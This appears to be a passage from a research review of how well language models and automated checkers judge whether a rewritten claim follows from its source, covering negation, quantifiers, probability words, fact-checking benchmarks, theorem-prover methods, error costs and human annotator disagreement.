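Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler skill in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. Their models had to decide whether a claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined, given a statement about the same event or a different one. For example, "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false but leaves "John visited PlaceB" open. The correct answer follows from a short formula:

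r = m × p₁ × p₂.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the signs of the two sentences, +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The factor m is 1 if the sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't. The claim is true if r is 1, false if r is −1 and undetermined if r is 0.

Of seven small open models, only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85 percent on all three basic tests. The other four scored below 60 percent when the events differed, so they often gave a definite answer that the text didn't support. On the hardest of these tests, which added two irrelevant statements, Qwen3-8B got 99 percent right and Phi-4 Mini 89 percent.

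Doan and colleagues then tested whether Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini reach their answers by something like the formula. They copied a small part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. The answer matched the prediction over 99 percent of the time when they copied the part that seemed to represent whether the signs agree, and 88 to 91 percent of the time when they copied the part that seemed to represent whether the events match. But the part for signs didn't transfer reliably between prompts with matching events and prompts with different ones, so the models don't seem to compute the formula in full.

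The formula covers only part of a checker's task because it requires the two events to match exactly. It doesn't apply when "poodle" becomes "dog". It also treats "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA" as unrelated, although they contradict each other.

A checker also has to work out which words a negation covers. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested models on this in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, using sentences from online reviews. They showed each model ten worked examples and then a new sentence, such as "I do not call customer service often". The model had to mark the words that "not" covers, in one of four formats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the score of a simple baseline.

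| Format of the answer | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out the words in the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Label every word 0 or 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

Qwen3-4B scored between zero and 76 percent on the same skill depending on the format, so a low score in one format doesn't prove that a model has misunderstood the sentence. The zero could mean only that it can't produce a string of digits of the right length. Even at the best score, though, about a quarter of the scopes were wrong. Both models are also very small, and GPT-J dates from 2021, so the results are weak evidence about larger models.

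### Frontier models and different meanings of "not"

Frontier models did far better in a test of whether a model can follow instructions about what "not" means. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Not What You Meant*. The test uses sets of rules in which "not" means that nothing establishes the claim, as when a court acquits a defendant whose guilt nobody has proved. Here is a simple example of the kind of rules involved:

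- Ann is on duty if Bo is not on duty.
- Bo is on duty if Ann is not on duty.

If people are on duty only when a rule puts them there, there are two possible outcomes, one with Ann on duty and one with Bo. The answer to "Is Ann on duty?" then depends on which of four readings the question specifies:

- Under the "credulous" reading, the answer is yes, because she is on duty in at least one outcome.
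- Under the "skeptical" reading, it is no, because she is not on duty in every outcome.
- Under the "well-founded" reading, it is undefined, because each rule depends on the other.
- Under the "proof search" reading, a program that tries to prove the answer never finishes.

Bao and colleagues generated 120 larger sets of rules and used logic programs to find the correct answers. Each prompt named one of the four readings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column, from a separate test, shows how often a model's answer changed when the same rules appeared in a different order.

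| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Proof search | Answer changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier models* | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 | 15 |
| *Open models* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 | 67 |
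| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 | 64 |

The three open models are smaller and date from 2024 or early 2025, so the gap doesn't show that open models in general are worse at this.

When the prompt didn't name a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 items. They gave a definite answer only if there was at least one consistent outcome and all consistent outcomes gave the same answer. This is close to the strict definition of entailment, which is encouraging for using such models as strict checkers. But the rules all follow a few fixed sentence patterns, and the frontier models were tested on rule sets of only one size.

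The smaller models improved when they only translated the rules into a logic program and another program worked out the answer. On 44 sets of rules under the well-founded reading, accuracy rose from 59 to 95 percent for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62 to 89 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49 to 74 percent for Llama 3. Much of their difficulty was therefore in applying the specified meaning of "not" rather than reading the rules.

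### "Might", "probably" and "certain"

Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on 13 patterns of inference with probability words. Ten patterns are valid, such as inferring "might" from "probably", and three are invalid, such as inferring "probably" from "might". The 14,320 prompts vary the names, the activities and the wording of the question.

Overall accuracy was misleading because many models favored one answer. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 55 percent by answering yes to nearly everything. Hasan and colleagues therefore also report a "competence floor", which is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of zero, and guessing gives 50 percent. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50 percent.

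Part of this poor result comes from confusing questions. Half of the main prompts use a negated question, such as "Does it not follow that Savir will certainly be at the party?" The answer key requires "yes", meaning that it doesn't follow, but many people would say "no" to express the same thing. When Hasan and colleagues tested this ambiguity directly, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78 percent of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 21 percent when it used "not correct" or "not valid".

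Positive questions are a better guide to how well a model would do as a checker, because a checker normally has to decide whether a rewrite follows from the original claim. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Valid inferences accepted (positive questions) | Invalid inferences rejected (positive questions) | Competence floor (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed models* | | | |
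| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89 | 87 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 65 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67 | 89 | 46 |
| *Open models* | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98 | 98 | 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81 | 83 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 50 | 47 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100 | 3 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher minimum score than Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus would be the safer checker on these items because Sonnet accepted about a third of the invalid inferences. A checker that accepts "probably" in place of "might" approves a claim stronger than its source. Even on positive questions, only ten of the 29 models did better than guessing on both valid and invalid inferences.

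Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and scored only the first word of each answer. The scores therefore measure how well models answer immediately, and a checker that reasons before answering may do better or worse.

### Generics and "all"

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested whether models distinguish a generic from an "all" statement by asking three versions of the same question:

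- From "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", can we defeasibly infer "Chuck is cute"?
- From the same premises, does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute?
- From "All cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute?

"Defeasibly" means that new information could overturn the conclusion. The correct answers are yes, no and yes, because Chuck could be an exception to the generic statement but not to the "all" statement. On this pattern, 28 models averaged 81 percent accuracy on the defeasible inference, 25 percent on the deductive inference from the generic and 75 percent on the deductive inference from "all". So the models usually treated a conclusion as guaranteed when it was only reasonable. They may have treated "cats" as "all cats", or they may have been biased toward answering yes.

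Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 96 percent of the uncontroversial defeasible inferences right, but on that test, accepting conclusions that a strict checker should reject counts as correct, so a good score on everyday reasoning doesn't show that a model is a strict checker.

Asking models to reason step by step often lowered their scores. Models that had scored above 75 percent on the defeasible inferences lost 11 percentage points on average, partly because they started to reject reasonable conclusions for not being certain. Two versions of GPT-4o improved, by 5 and 17 points. All 28 models date from 2023 or 2024, so these results may not apply to current models, which developers train to reason at length.

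### From test sentences to ordinary prose

Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini did much worse on negation in sentences from MNLI than in the tidier sentences about John and PlaceA. Doan and colleagues tested them on 155 groups of MNLI pairs. Each group has four pairs, because each of two sentences appears with and without a negation. Qwen3-8B judged 80 percent of the pairs correctly and Phi-4 Mini 55 percent. Qwen3-8B got all four pairs right in 55 percent of the groups, and Phi-4 Mini in 18 percent. Some of the drop may come from MNLI's labels, which reflect what its annotators thought followed.

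Even a carefully built test can have doubtful answers in its key. MED labels "He approached the boy reading a magazine" as entailing "He approached the boy reading a book", which is correct only if a magazine counts as a book. In one item from Hasan and colleagues' test, the premises are that Savir will probably attend an event and that he will probably give a presentation. The expected answer is that it doesn't follow that he will probably do both. But it does follow if the presentation is at the event, because he can't give it without attending. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the conclusion in 56 percent of items like this one, compared with 96 percent when the premises were about two different people. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been sensible readings of the text.

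Models may also have seen published test items during training. MED has been public since 2019, so a high score from a newer model could partly reflect memorization. Kirkpatrick and Sterken guarded against a related problem, the use of factual knowledge, by including made-up words, as in "Zarpies live in the ocean". Bao and colleagues can generate new sets of rules as needed.

New items don't fully solve the problem, because a model can learn the style of a test without learning the skill. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on correct solutions presented as short narratives. Its score on new items in that style rose from 18 to 40 out of 44. When the same items used abstract wording, such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", its score fell from 30 to 28.

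Most of these tests also examine one construction at a time, while a single rewrite can change several. Suppose a model changes "No patient under 50 returned to the hospital within a week" to "Few patients returned to the hospital within a month". Replacing "no" with "few" weakens the claim, but including older patients and a longer period strengthens it, so the rewrite doesn't follow from the original. High scores on separate tests of quantifiers and broader terms wouldn't guarantee that a checker rejects this rewrite. After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa made no mistakes when exactly one negation affected the changed word, but it got 91 percent of the pairs wrong when two did.

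## Automated checkers on ordinary claims

An automated checker takes two texts and judges whether the first supports the second. To check a rewrite, a developer would enter the source claim as the first text and the rewrite as the second. The table describes four kinds of checker.

| Kind | Input | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | A document and a claim | A model trained on labeled pairs reads both texts once | A score, usually from 0 to 1, and a verdict based on a cutoff |
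| Language model as judge | Both texts and a written instruction | A general-purpose model follows the instruction, with or without reasoning first | A short answer, such as "yes" or "no" |
| Natural-logic system | Evidence sentences and a claim | The system matches phrases, labels how each pair is related and combines the labels | A verdict and a proof |
| Translation into formal logic | One or more premises and a conclusion | A language model translates them into formulas, and a theorem prover looks for a proof | True, false or uncertain |

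### Trained classifiers

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trained small models to check whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4 helped create the training data. For each atomic claim, it wrote two sentences that support the claim only when combined. For example, if the claim is that an airline lost money in 2019, one sentence could give its revenue and the other its costs. GPT-4 then wrote one passage with both sentences and others that left one out, which usually made the claim unsupported. A second method deleted sentences from real documents.

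Tang and colleagues also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. It now combines 11 datasets. The score for each dataset is

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) / 2,

and the overall score is the average across datasets. Guessing scores about 50 percent. The best MiniCheck model scored 74.7 percent, close to GPT-4's 75.3 percent, at less than one four-hundredth of the cost.

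Scores have risen slowly since then. A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, was trained on data generated by Llama 3.1 405B, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports its score as 77.4 percent. By November 2026 the best published score was 79.5 percent, from nimble-v4-max, a decision model. Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability without writing any text.

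Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report the same score for a system that combines two decision models with a frontier language model. They founded the company that sells the system, but they have released its predictions so that others can recompute the score.

### Language models as judges

A model used as a judge needs only a prompt. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) used the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" and required a one-word answer. Other prompts give more guidance. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tells the model to pay attention to numbers, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately", which often change in a rewrite. *ThinknCheck* (2026) asks for a short chain of reasoning before the verdict.

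Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a decision model that costs about 187 times less to run. They told both models to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing from the evidence, wrong, or too broad. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8 percent and Jev 73.3 percent. These similar overall scores hide a difference in how often the models approved unsupported claims, which was 28 times out of 198 for GPT-6 Astra and 46 for Jev.

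Worked examples in the prompt can make an automated judge too lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge of answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were labeled "yes", the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than human raters' on one dataset and 19.5 points higher on another. An equally large majority of "no" examples had no such effect. A developer who shows a judge mostly good rewrites may therefore cause it to approve bad ones.

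### Natural-logic systems

Natural-logic fact-checkers show which change led to their verdict. Suppose the evidence is "Mirzakhani won the Fields Medal in 2014" and the claim is "Mirzakhani won a mathematics prize in 2014". The system matches "the Fields Medal" with "a mathematics prize", labels the change as forward entailment and finds no other changes, so its verdict is that the evidence supports the claim.

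In *ProoFVer* (2021), a language model writes the whole proof as a series of matched phrases and relations. A finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states, then reads the relations in order. Each relation can move the automaton to a new state, and the final state is the verdict. *QA-NatVer* (2023) first matches phrases in the claim with phrases in the evidence, then chooses each relation by answering questions. For the example above, one question might be whether the Fields Medal is a mathematics prize.

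Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, prompted general-purpose models so that they didn't need training data with natural-logic labels. Their system beat the methods they compared it with on most datasets. They describe its accuracy as competitive with that of a version that skips natural logic, so the main benefit of natural logic may be that it produces a proof a person can inspect. None of the six best published systems on LLM-AggreFact in November 2026 used natural logic, so this approach is hard to compare with the others.

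### Translation into formal logic

*A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) traces the use of theorem provers for textual entailment to work by Johan Bos and Katja Markert in 2005. Language models now do the translation. "Every poodle barked" becomes

∀x (Poodle(x) → Barked(x)),

which means that anything that is a poodle barked. To prove "Every poodle made a noise", the prover also needs the premise that anything that barked made a noise.

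*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) separates choosing the vocabulary from writing the formula, because either step can go wrong on its own. If the translator writes "Barked" in one formula and "DidBark" in the other, the prover will treat them as unrelated and find no proof.

A model can also supply missing premises. The method in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) starts with a set of explanatory facts, tries to prove the conclusion and uses any failed steps to revise the facts. If a checker for rewrites works this way, each added premise needs to be verified separately, because a system that can keep adding facts can make almost any rewrite follow from the original. For example, it could "prove" that a man who was not born in Paris was not born in France by adding the false premise that everyone born in France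 was born in Paris.

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) compared several methods on two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProverQA. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across five language models.

| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reasons step by step | 80.9 | 65.0 |
| Translate the whole problem, then call a prover | 77.5 | 71.5 |
| Logic-LM: revise the translation after error messages | 83.1 | 73.9 |
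| LINC: translate several times and take a majority vote | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| CLOVER: translate each sentence in parts and check the formulas | 76.0 | 72.6 |
| Hybrid: check each step of the model's own proof | 88.4 | 78.8 |

In Canoğlu and Qara's hybrid method, a language model writes a proof and gives an answer, and the theorem prover Prover9 checks each step. If the model answered "uncertain", Prover9 tries to settle the question from the premises and the steps that passed. The system keeps any "true" or "false" answer from the model even if some steps failed, so a definite answer doesn't always come with a valid proof.

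Mistranslation was the main source of the prover's wrong answers. The prover gave 52 wrong answers when it tried to settle uncertain cases, and 41 came from formulas that contradicted each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker with this fault could approve any rewrite. The prover also rejected between 21 and 29 percent of steps that reworded something or combined several inferences, compared with 3 percent of steps that applied a single basic rule. A checker could therefore raise many false alarms on paraphrased rewrites.

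The method also uses first-order logic, which can express "all", "some" and "exactly three" but not "most". Generic sentences and words such as "may" and "probably" would need other logics, which Canoğlu and Qara did not test.

### From evidence documents to one-sentence rewrites

A checker that does well on LLM-AggreFact may still be poor at comparing a sentence with its generalization. Much of the difficulty with a long document is finding and combining the evidence. MiniCheck's training data reflects this, since most of its unsupported claims are ones where the document lacks a piece of the evidence. When the checker compares a single sentence with its rewrite, it already has all the evidence, and the answer may depend on one "not".

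Some evidence suggests that checking short texts and checking documents are separate skills. Tang and colleagues tested a version of the same base model trained only on ANLI, an NLI dataset of short texts. It scored 61.4 percent on LLM-AggreFact, 13 points below the best MiniCheck model. Training on short texts therefore did little for checking documents, and training on documents may also do little for checking short texts.

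Shared wording can mislead automated checkers. Godbole and Jia measured overlap as the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document. On summaries and long answers to questions, the five checkers they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. The checkers were also more likely to reject supported claims when overlap was low. A one-sentence rewrite usually has high overlap with the original even when it doesn't follow from it. For example, "He was not born in France" doesn't follow from "He was not born in Paris", but four of its five two-word sequences appear in the original.

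Some safeguards for documents may also work badly on generalizations. Hobbs and Hinson tested a system with a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Such a rule could easily reject "born in the 1890s" as a rewrite of "born in 1897".

Short texts aren't necessarily harder, however. The same system scored 81.0 percent on documents of under 200 words and 77.4 percent on those of 800 words or more. Most of the short documents are still longer than a sentence, and the scores don't separate claims with negations or quantifiers from the rest, so a developer would have to test a checker on actual rewrites, including negated ones.

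### Sensitivity to surface wording

To group a model's sampled answers by meaning, Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to list the distinct ones. The usual method treats two answers as the same if an NLI model classifies each as entailing the other. They avoided this method, complaining that NLI models lack deep understanding and are too sensitive to surface variations.

Several tests support the complaint. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, found that small wording changes that kept the meaning reduced NLI models' performance by an average of 13 percent on familiar kinds of data and 24 percent on unfamiliar ones. In a test of this kind described in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a language model paraphrases the second sentence of each pair, and the paraphrase counts only if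 an NLI model judges that it and the original entail each other. The NLI model can misjudge this, so some of the changed answers may have been correct because the paraphrase had changed the meaning.

*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023) reports a smaller effect. Models changed their predictions on 8 to 16 percent of paraphrased examples.

In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replaced a word that appeared in both sentences of a problem, such as "girl", with another that fit the context, so that the reasoning stayed the same. Models did almost as well on individual variants as on the original problems. But when a problem counted as solved only if a model got at least 60 percent of its variants right, accuracy was significantly lower than on the originals, and it fell further as that threshold rose.

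Using a language model instead doesn't guarantee an improvement. Zgreabăn and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which generally did worse than the trained NLI models. Dikaios and colleagues found that five small language models scored 50 to 81 percent on MNLI, while the best trained models score 91 to 92 percent. Neither group tested a frontier model, so a stronger model might avoid the problem. Translations into formal language can also vary with the wording of the original. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that paraphrasing mathematical statements changed how often a model's translations were valid code.

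The complaint therefore seems justified for NLI models, but small language models have the same weakness. A developer can test any checker for this weakness by wording the same rewrite in several ways and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### The cost of each kind of error

A checker can accept a rewrite that doesn't follow from the original claim or reject one that does. In do Rosario and Atef's view, wrongly accepting a rewrite is worse, since a wrong rejection may only require another attempt. Hobbs and Hinson point out that wrong rejections also waste reviewers' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

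Let *b* be the probability that a rewrite doesn't follow, *A* the cost of accepting a bad rewrite and *R* the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting has the lower expected cost if

b × A < (1 − b) × R, or equivalently b < R / (A + R).

If accepting a bad rewrite is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the checker should accept a rewrite only if *b*, the probability that the rewrite is bad, is below 10 percent. MiniCheck's default cutoff of 0.5 would make sense if both errors were equally bad and its scores were accurate probabilities.

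When a checker rejects a good rewrite, the harm depends on what replaces it. A model simplifying someone else's text can go back to the original wording, but one softening its own doubtful answer has to try another rewrite or delete the claim, because the original may be false.

Even an accurate checker can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose 4 percent of rewrites don't follow, which is close to the share of defective steps in the hand check by Goren and colleagues. A checker catches 90 percent of the bad rewrites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 rewrites, 400 are bad, and the checker flags 360 of them and accepts 40. It also flags 480 of the 9,600 good rewrites and accepts 9,120. The share of flagged rewrites that are really bad is

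360 / (360 + 480) ≈ 43%,

and the share of accepted rewrites that are still bad is

40 / (40 + 9,120) ≈ 0.4%.

Rewrites that the checker accepts are much less likely to be bad than unchecked ones, but more than half of its warnings are false. If 20 percent of rewrites were bad, 82 percent of its warnings would be correct, but 2.6 percent of the rewrites it accepted would be bad.

Real checkers are less accurate than this, at least on documents. The table applies the error rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured on LLM-AggreFact to the same 10,000 rewrites. Rates for one-sentence rewrites could be quite different.

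| Checker | Bad rewrites caught | Good rewrites flagged | Flagged rewrites that are bad | Accepted rewrites that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 43% | 0.4% |
| GauntletScore | 77% | 18% | 15% | 1.1% |
| One of its decision models alone | 67% | 11% | 20% | 1.5% |

Using two checkers can reduce either false warnings or missed bad rewrites, but reducing one increases the other. Suppose both checkers are as accurate as the one in the example and make independent mistakes. If the system warns only when both checkers flag a rewrite, 93 percent of its warnings are correct, but the share of accepted rewrites that are bad rises to 0.8 percent. If it warns when either checker flags a rewrite, that share falls to about 0.05 percent, but only 30 percent of its warnings are correct.

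Real checkers miss some of the same errors, so the actual effects would be smaller. But they also differ a good deal. Godbole and Jia compared the claims that GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two checkers agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one rejected.

### A combined check on two rewrites

A checker for rewrites could combine several of these methods in four steps. The table shows how the steps would apply to two rewrites, one with a negation and one with a quantifier. This checker is an untested illustration.

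| | Negated claim | Quantified claim |
|---|---|---|
| Source claim | The vaccine did not cause heart inflammation in the trial | Most patients who took the drug twice a day recovered within a week |
| Rewrite | The vaccine did not cause side effects in the trial | Most patients who took the drug recovered within a month |
| 1. Find the edits | "Heart inflammation" becomes "side effects" | "Twice a day" is gone, and "a week" becomes "a month" |
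| 2. Mark the context of each edit | Downward-monotone, because of "not" | Non-monotone for "twice a day", upward-monotone for "a week" |
| 3. Test the lexical step | The new term is broader | Both new phrases are broader |
| 4. Ask for a counterexample | The vaccine caused headaches but no heart inflammation | 8 of 10 patients on two daily doses recovered within a week, but none of 30 patients on one daily dose recovered within a month |
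| Verdict | Reject | Reject |

In the counterexample for the quantified claim, the source is true because 8 of 10 is most, but the rewrite is false because only 8 of all 40 patients recovered within a month. The check also shows that the model can repair the rewrite by restoring "twice a day". The change from a week to a month is safe, so the repaired claim can be "Most patients who took the drug twice a day recovered within a month".

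Existing systems perform each of these steps in some form. MacCartney and Manning's NatLog handled the first three. The system in *QA-NatVer* matches phrases and uses a language model to determine how they are related. The rule-based program that researchers compared with MED performs the second step, marking contexts.

For the fourth step, Mace4, a program that comes with Prover9, searches for small situations in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. CLOVER uses a similar search to check its translations. A language model could propose counterexamples in ordinary words, but something else should verify that the source claim is true and the rewrite is false in the proposed situation.

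A verified counterexample is enough to reject a rewrite, whatever the other steps found. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the rewrite follows, because the model may have missed a counterexample that exists. The check should therefore approve a rewrite only if the first three steps show that it follows and the fourth finds no counterexample. If each of the first three steps is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 86 percent of the time, so the search for a counterexample could catch mistakes they make.

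The fourth step can also help where the rules of monotonicity don't apply, as when a rewrite adds "probably".

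## How far people agree on what follows

Researchers usually score a checker by how often its verdicts match labels people assigned. If people disagree about what follows from a claim, a mismatch doesn't always mean the checker is wrong. People also disagree about which of two texts sounds more certain or more specific, but that affects a checker's score less directly.

Godbole and Jia compared checkers on the assumption that the labels in LLM-AggreFact are accurate and largely unambiguous. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 claims from that benchmark and three other datasets. Four language models judged every claim, and the researchers then inspected 344 claims where a well-argued verdict contradicted the label. They concluded that 117 labels (6.7 percent of the total) were wrong and 159 claims (9.1 percent) were ambiguous. The verdict on one ambiguous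 claim depended on whether the reader knew that the Red Devils are Manchester United.

After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, a version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models. The percentages don't apply to the original datasets, because the researchers had filtered and rebalanced the claims. They may also have missed some wrong labels or ambiguous claims, since they didn't inspect claims on which all four models agreed with the label.

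### Fifty ratings and a hundred labels

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked whether such disagreement is just noise. They had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs from five datasets, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable raters, they were left with 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

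If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair should cluster around a single value. They did for most pairs, so people usually agreed. For about 20 percent of the pairs, though, the ratings formed a substantial second cluster. In one of these pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Models with several clusters generally predicted held-back ratings at least as well as models with one.

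In a separate test, raters agreed less when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to read, so fatigue may explain part of the increase.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from two NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The first sentence in each SNLI pair is a photo caption, while MNLI draws on many kinds of writing. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes only pairs on which three of the five original labels agreed. Annotators had to pass a test, and the researchers kept checking them on pairs with nearly unanimous answers. The table shows three of the pairs, slightly shortened.

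| First sentence | Second sentence | Original five labels | New 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols | 2 entailment, 3 neutral | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

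The most common label changed for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. In the first row, the new majority matches the strict answer, because the headphones could be silent. In the third row, it moves away from the strict answer, even though Adrin might cock his pistols only to frighten someone. More labels therefore give a steadier measure of what readers infer, but that can still differ from what the text strictly entails.

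A second group of annotators labeled samples of the pairs, giving each pair 100 labels, and the proportion choosing each label was nearly the same as in the first group. But the two groups' majority labels matched on only 94 percent of the SNLI pairs and 86 percent of the MNLI pairs. A checker that perfectly predicted one group's majority labels would therefore score about 86 percent against the other group's on these MNLI pairs.

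### Mistakes and different readings

Some disagreement is plainly error. *MonaLog* (2019) describes hand corrections to SICK, another dataset of sentence pairs, that changed 409 of 3,016 labels, or 14 percent. But annotators can also have good reasons for understanding the same sentence differently. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) allows for both explanations, listing ten sources of disagreement in three groups: uncertain sentence meaning, incomplete guidelines and annotators' behavior.

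In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate annotation errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labeled 500 ChaosNLI items and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

In one item, annotators judged whether the claim that preprinted inserts can cost as much as $5 follows from the statement that a newspaper's price for them "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents". Two annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The annotators who chose entailment and contradiction later rejected their own explanations, which left neutral as the only label. Neutral is also the right answer on a strict reading, since a low minimum price doesn't determine the maximum.

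Annotators rejected at least one of their own answers in 188 of the 500 items. Removing those answers raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50. Error therefore explains some of the disagreement, but much of it remained after the annotators reviewed their own answers.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same judgments statistically and concluded that lasting differences between annotators describe the data better than a single shared truth with random errors. The evidence is limited because there were only four annotators. They differed most in how readily they accepted explanations, which may mean that some applied a stricter standard. If so, clearer instructions could remove part of the disagreement.

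People who disagree are often confident. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five people labeled each of 225 SNLI items and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. This fits the idea that people hold competing interpretations, although someone who has misread a sentence can also be confident. When the same people saw the original photo instead of its caption, disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85.

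### Choi's two studies of negation and quantifiers

Words such as "not" and "most" could cause disagreement, because some readers may overlook how they change an inference. Choi tested this idea twice with a rule-based program that looks for downward-monotone and non-monotone operators. Both studies compared items whose second sentence contains such an operator with items whose second sentence doesn't. If we draw one item at random from each group, the effect size is

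δ = P(people agree more on the item with an operator) − P(people agree more on the item without one).

The first study, *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found a δ of −0.284 across the 3,113 ChaosNLI items. The negative value means that people tended to disagree more on items with an operator. When an item with an operator was compared with one without, people agreed less on the item with the operator about 64 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

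Part of this difference comes from combining two datasets. People disagreed more on MNLI in general, and about 31 percent of its items had an operator, compared with 4 percent in SNLI. Within MNLI, the difference between downward-monotone and upward-monotone items was only −0.110. Operators explained only 3 to 4 percent of the variation in disagreement between items. Choi calculated that the program's mistakes could, in the worst case, account for most of the effect.

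The second study used the full SNLI and MNLI development sets, which have five labels per item. MNLI has a "matched" set, with the same kinds of writing as its training data, and a "mismatched" set, with other kinds. Choi predicted a negative δ in advance and set 0.10 as the smallest effect worth considering.

| Dataset | Items with an operator | Items without | δ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
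| SNLI | 551 | 9,435 | +0.032 | −0.011 to +0.075 |
| MNLI, matched | 3,329 | 6,671 | +0.045 | +0.024 to +0.066 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 3,402 | 6,544 | +0.059 | +0.038 to +0.079 |

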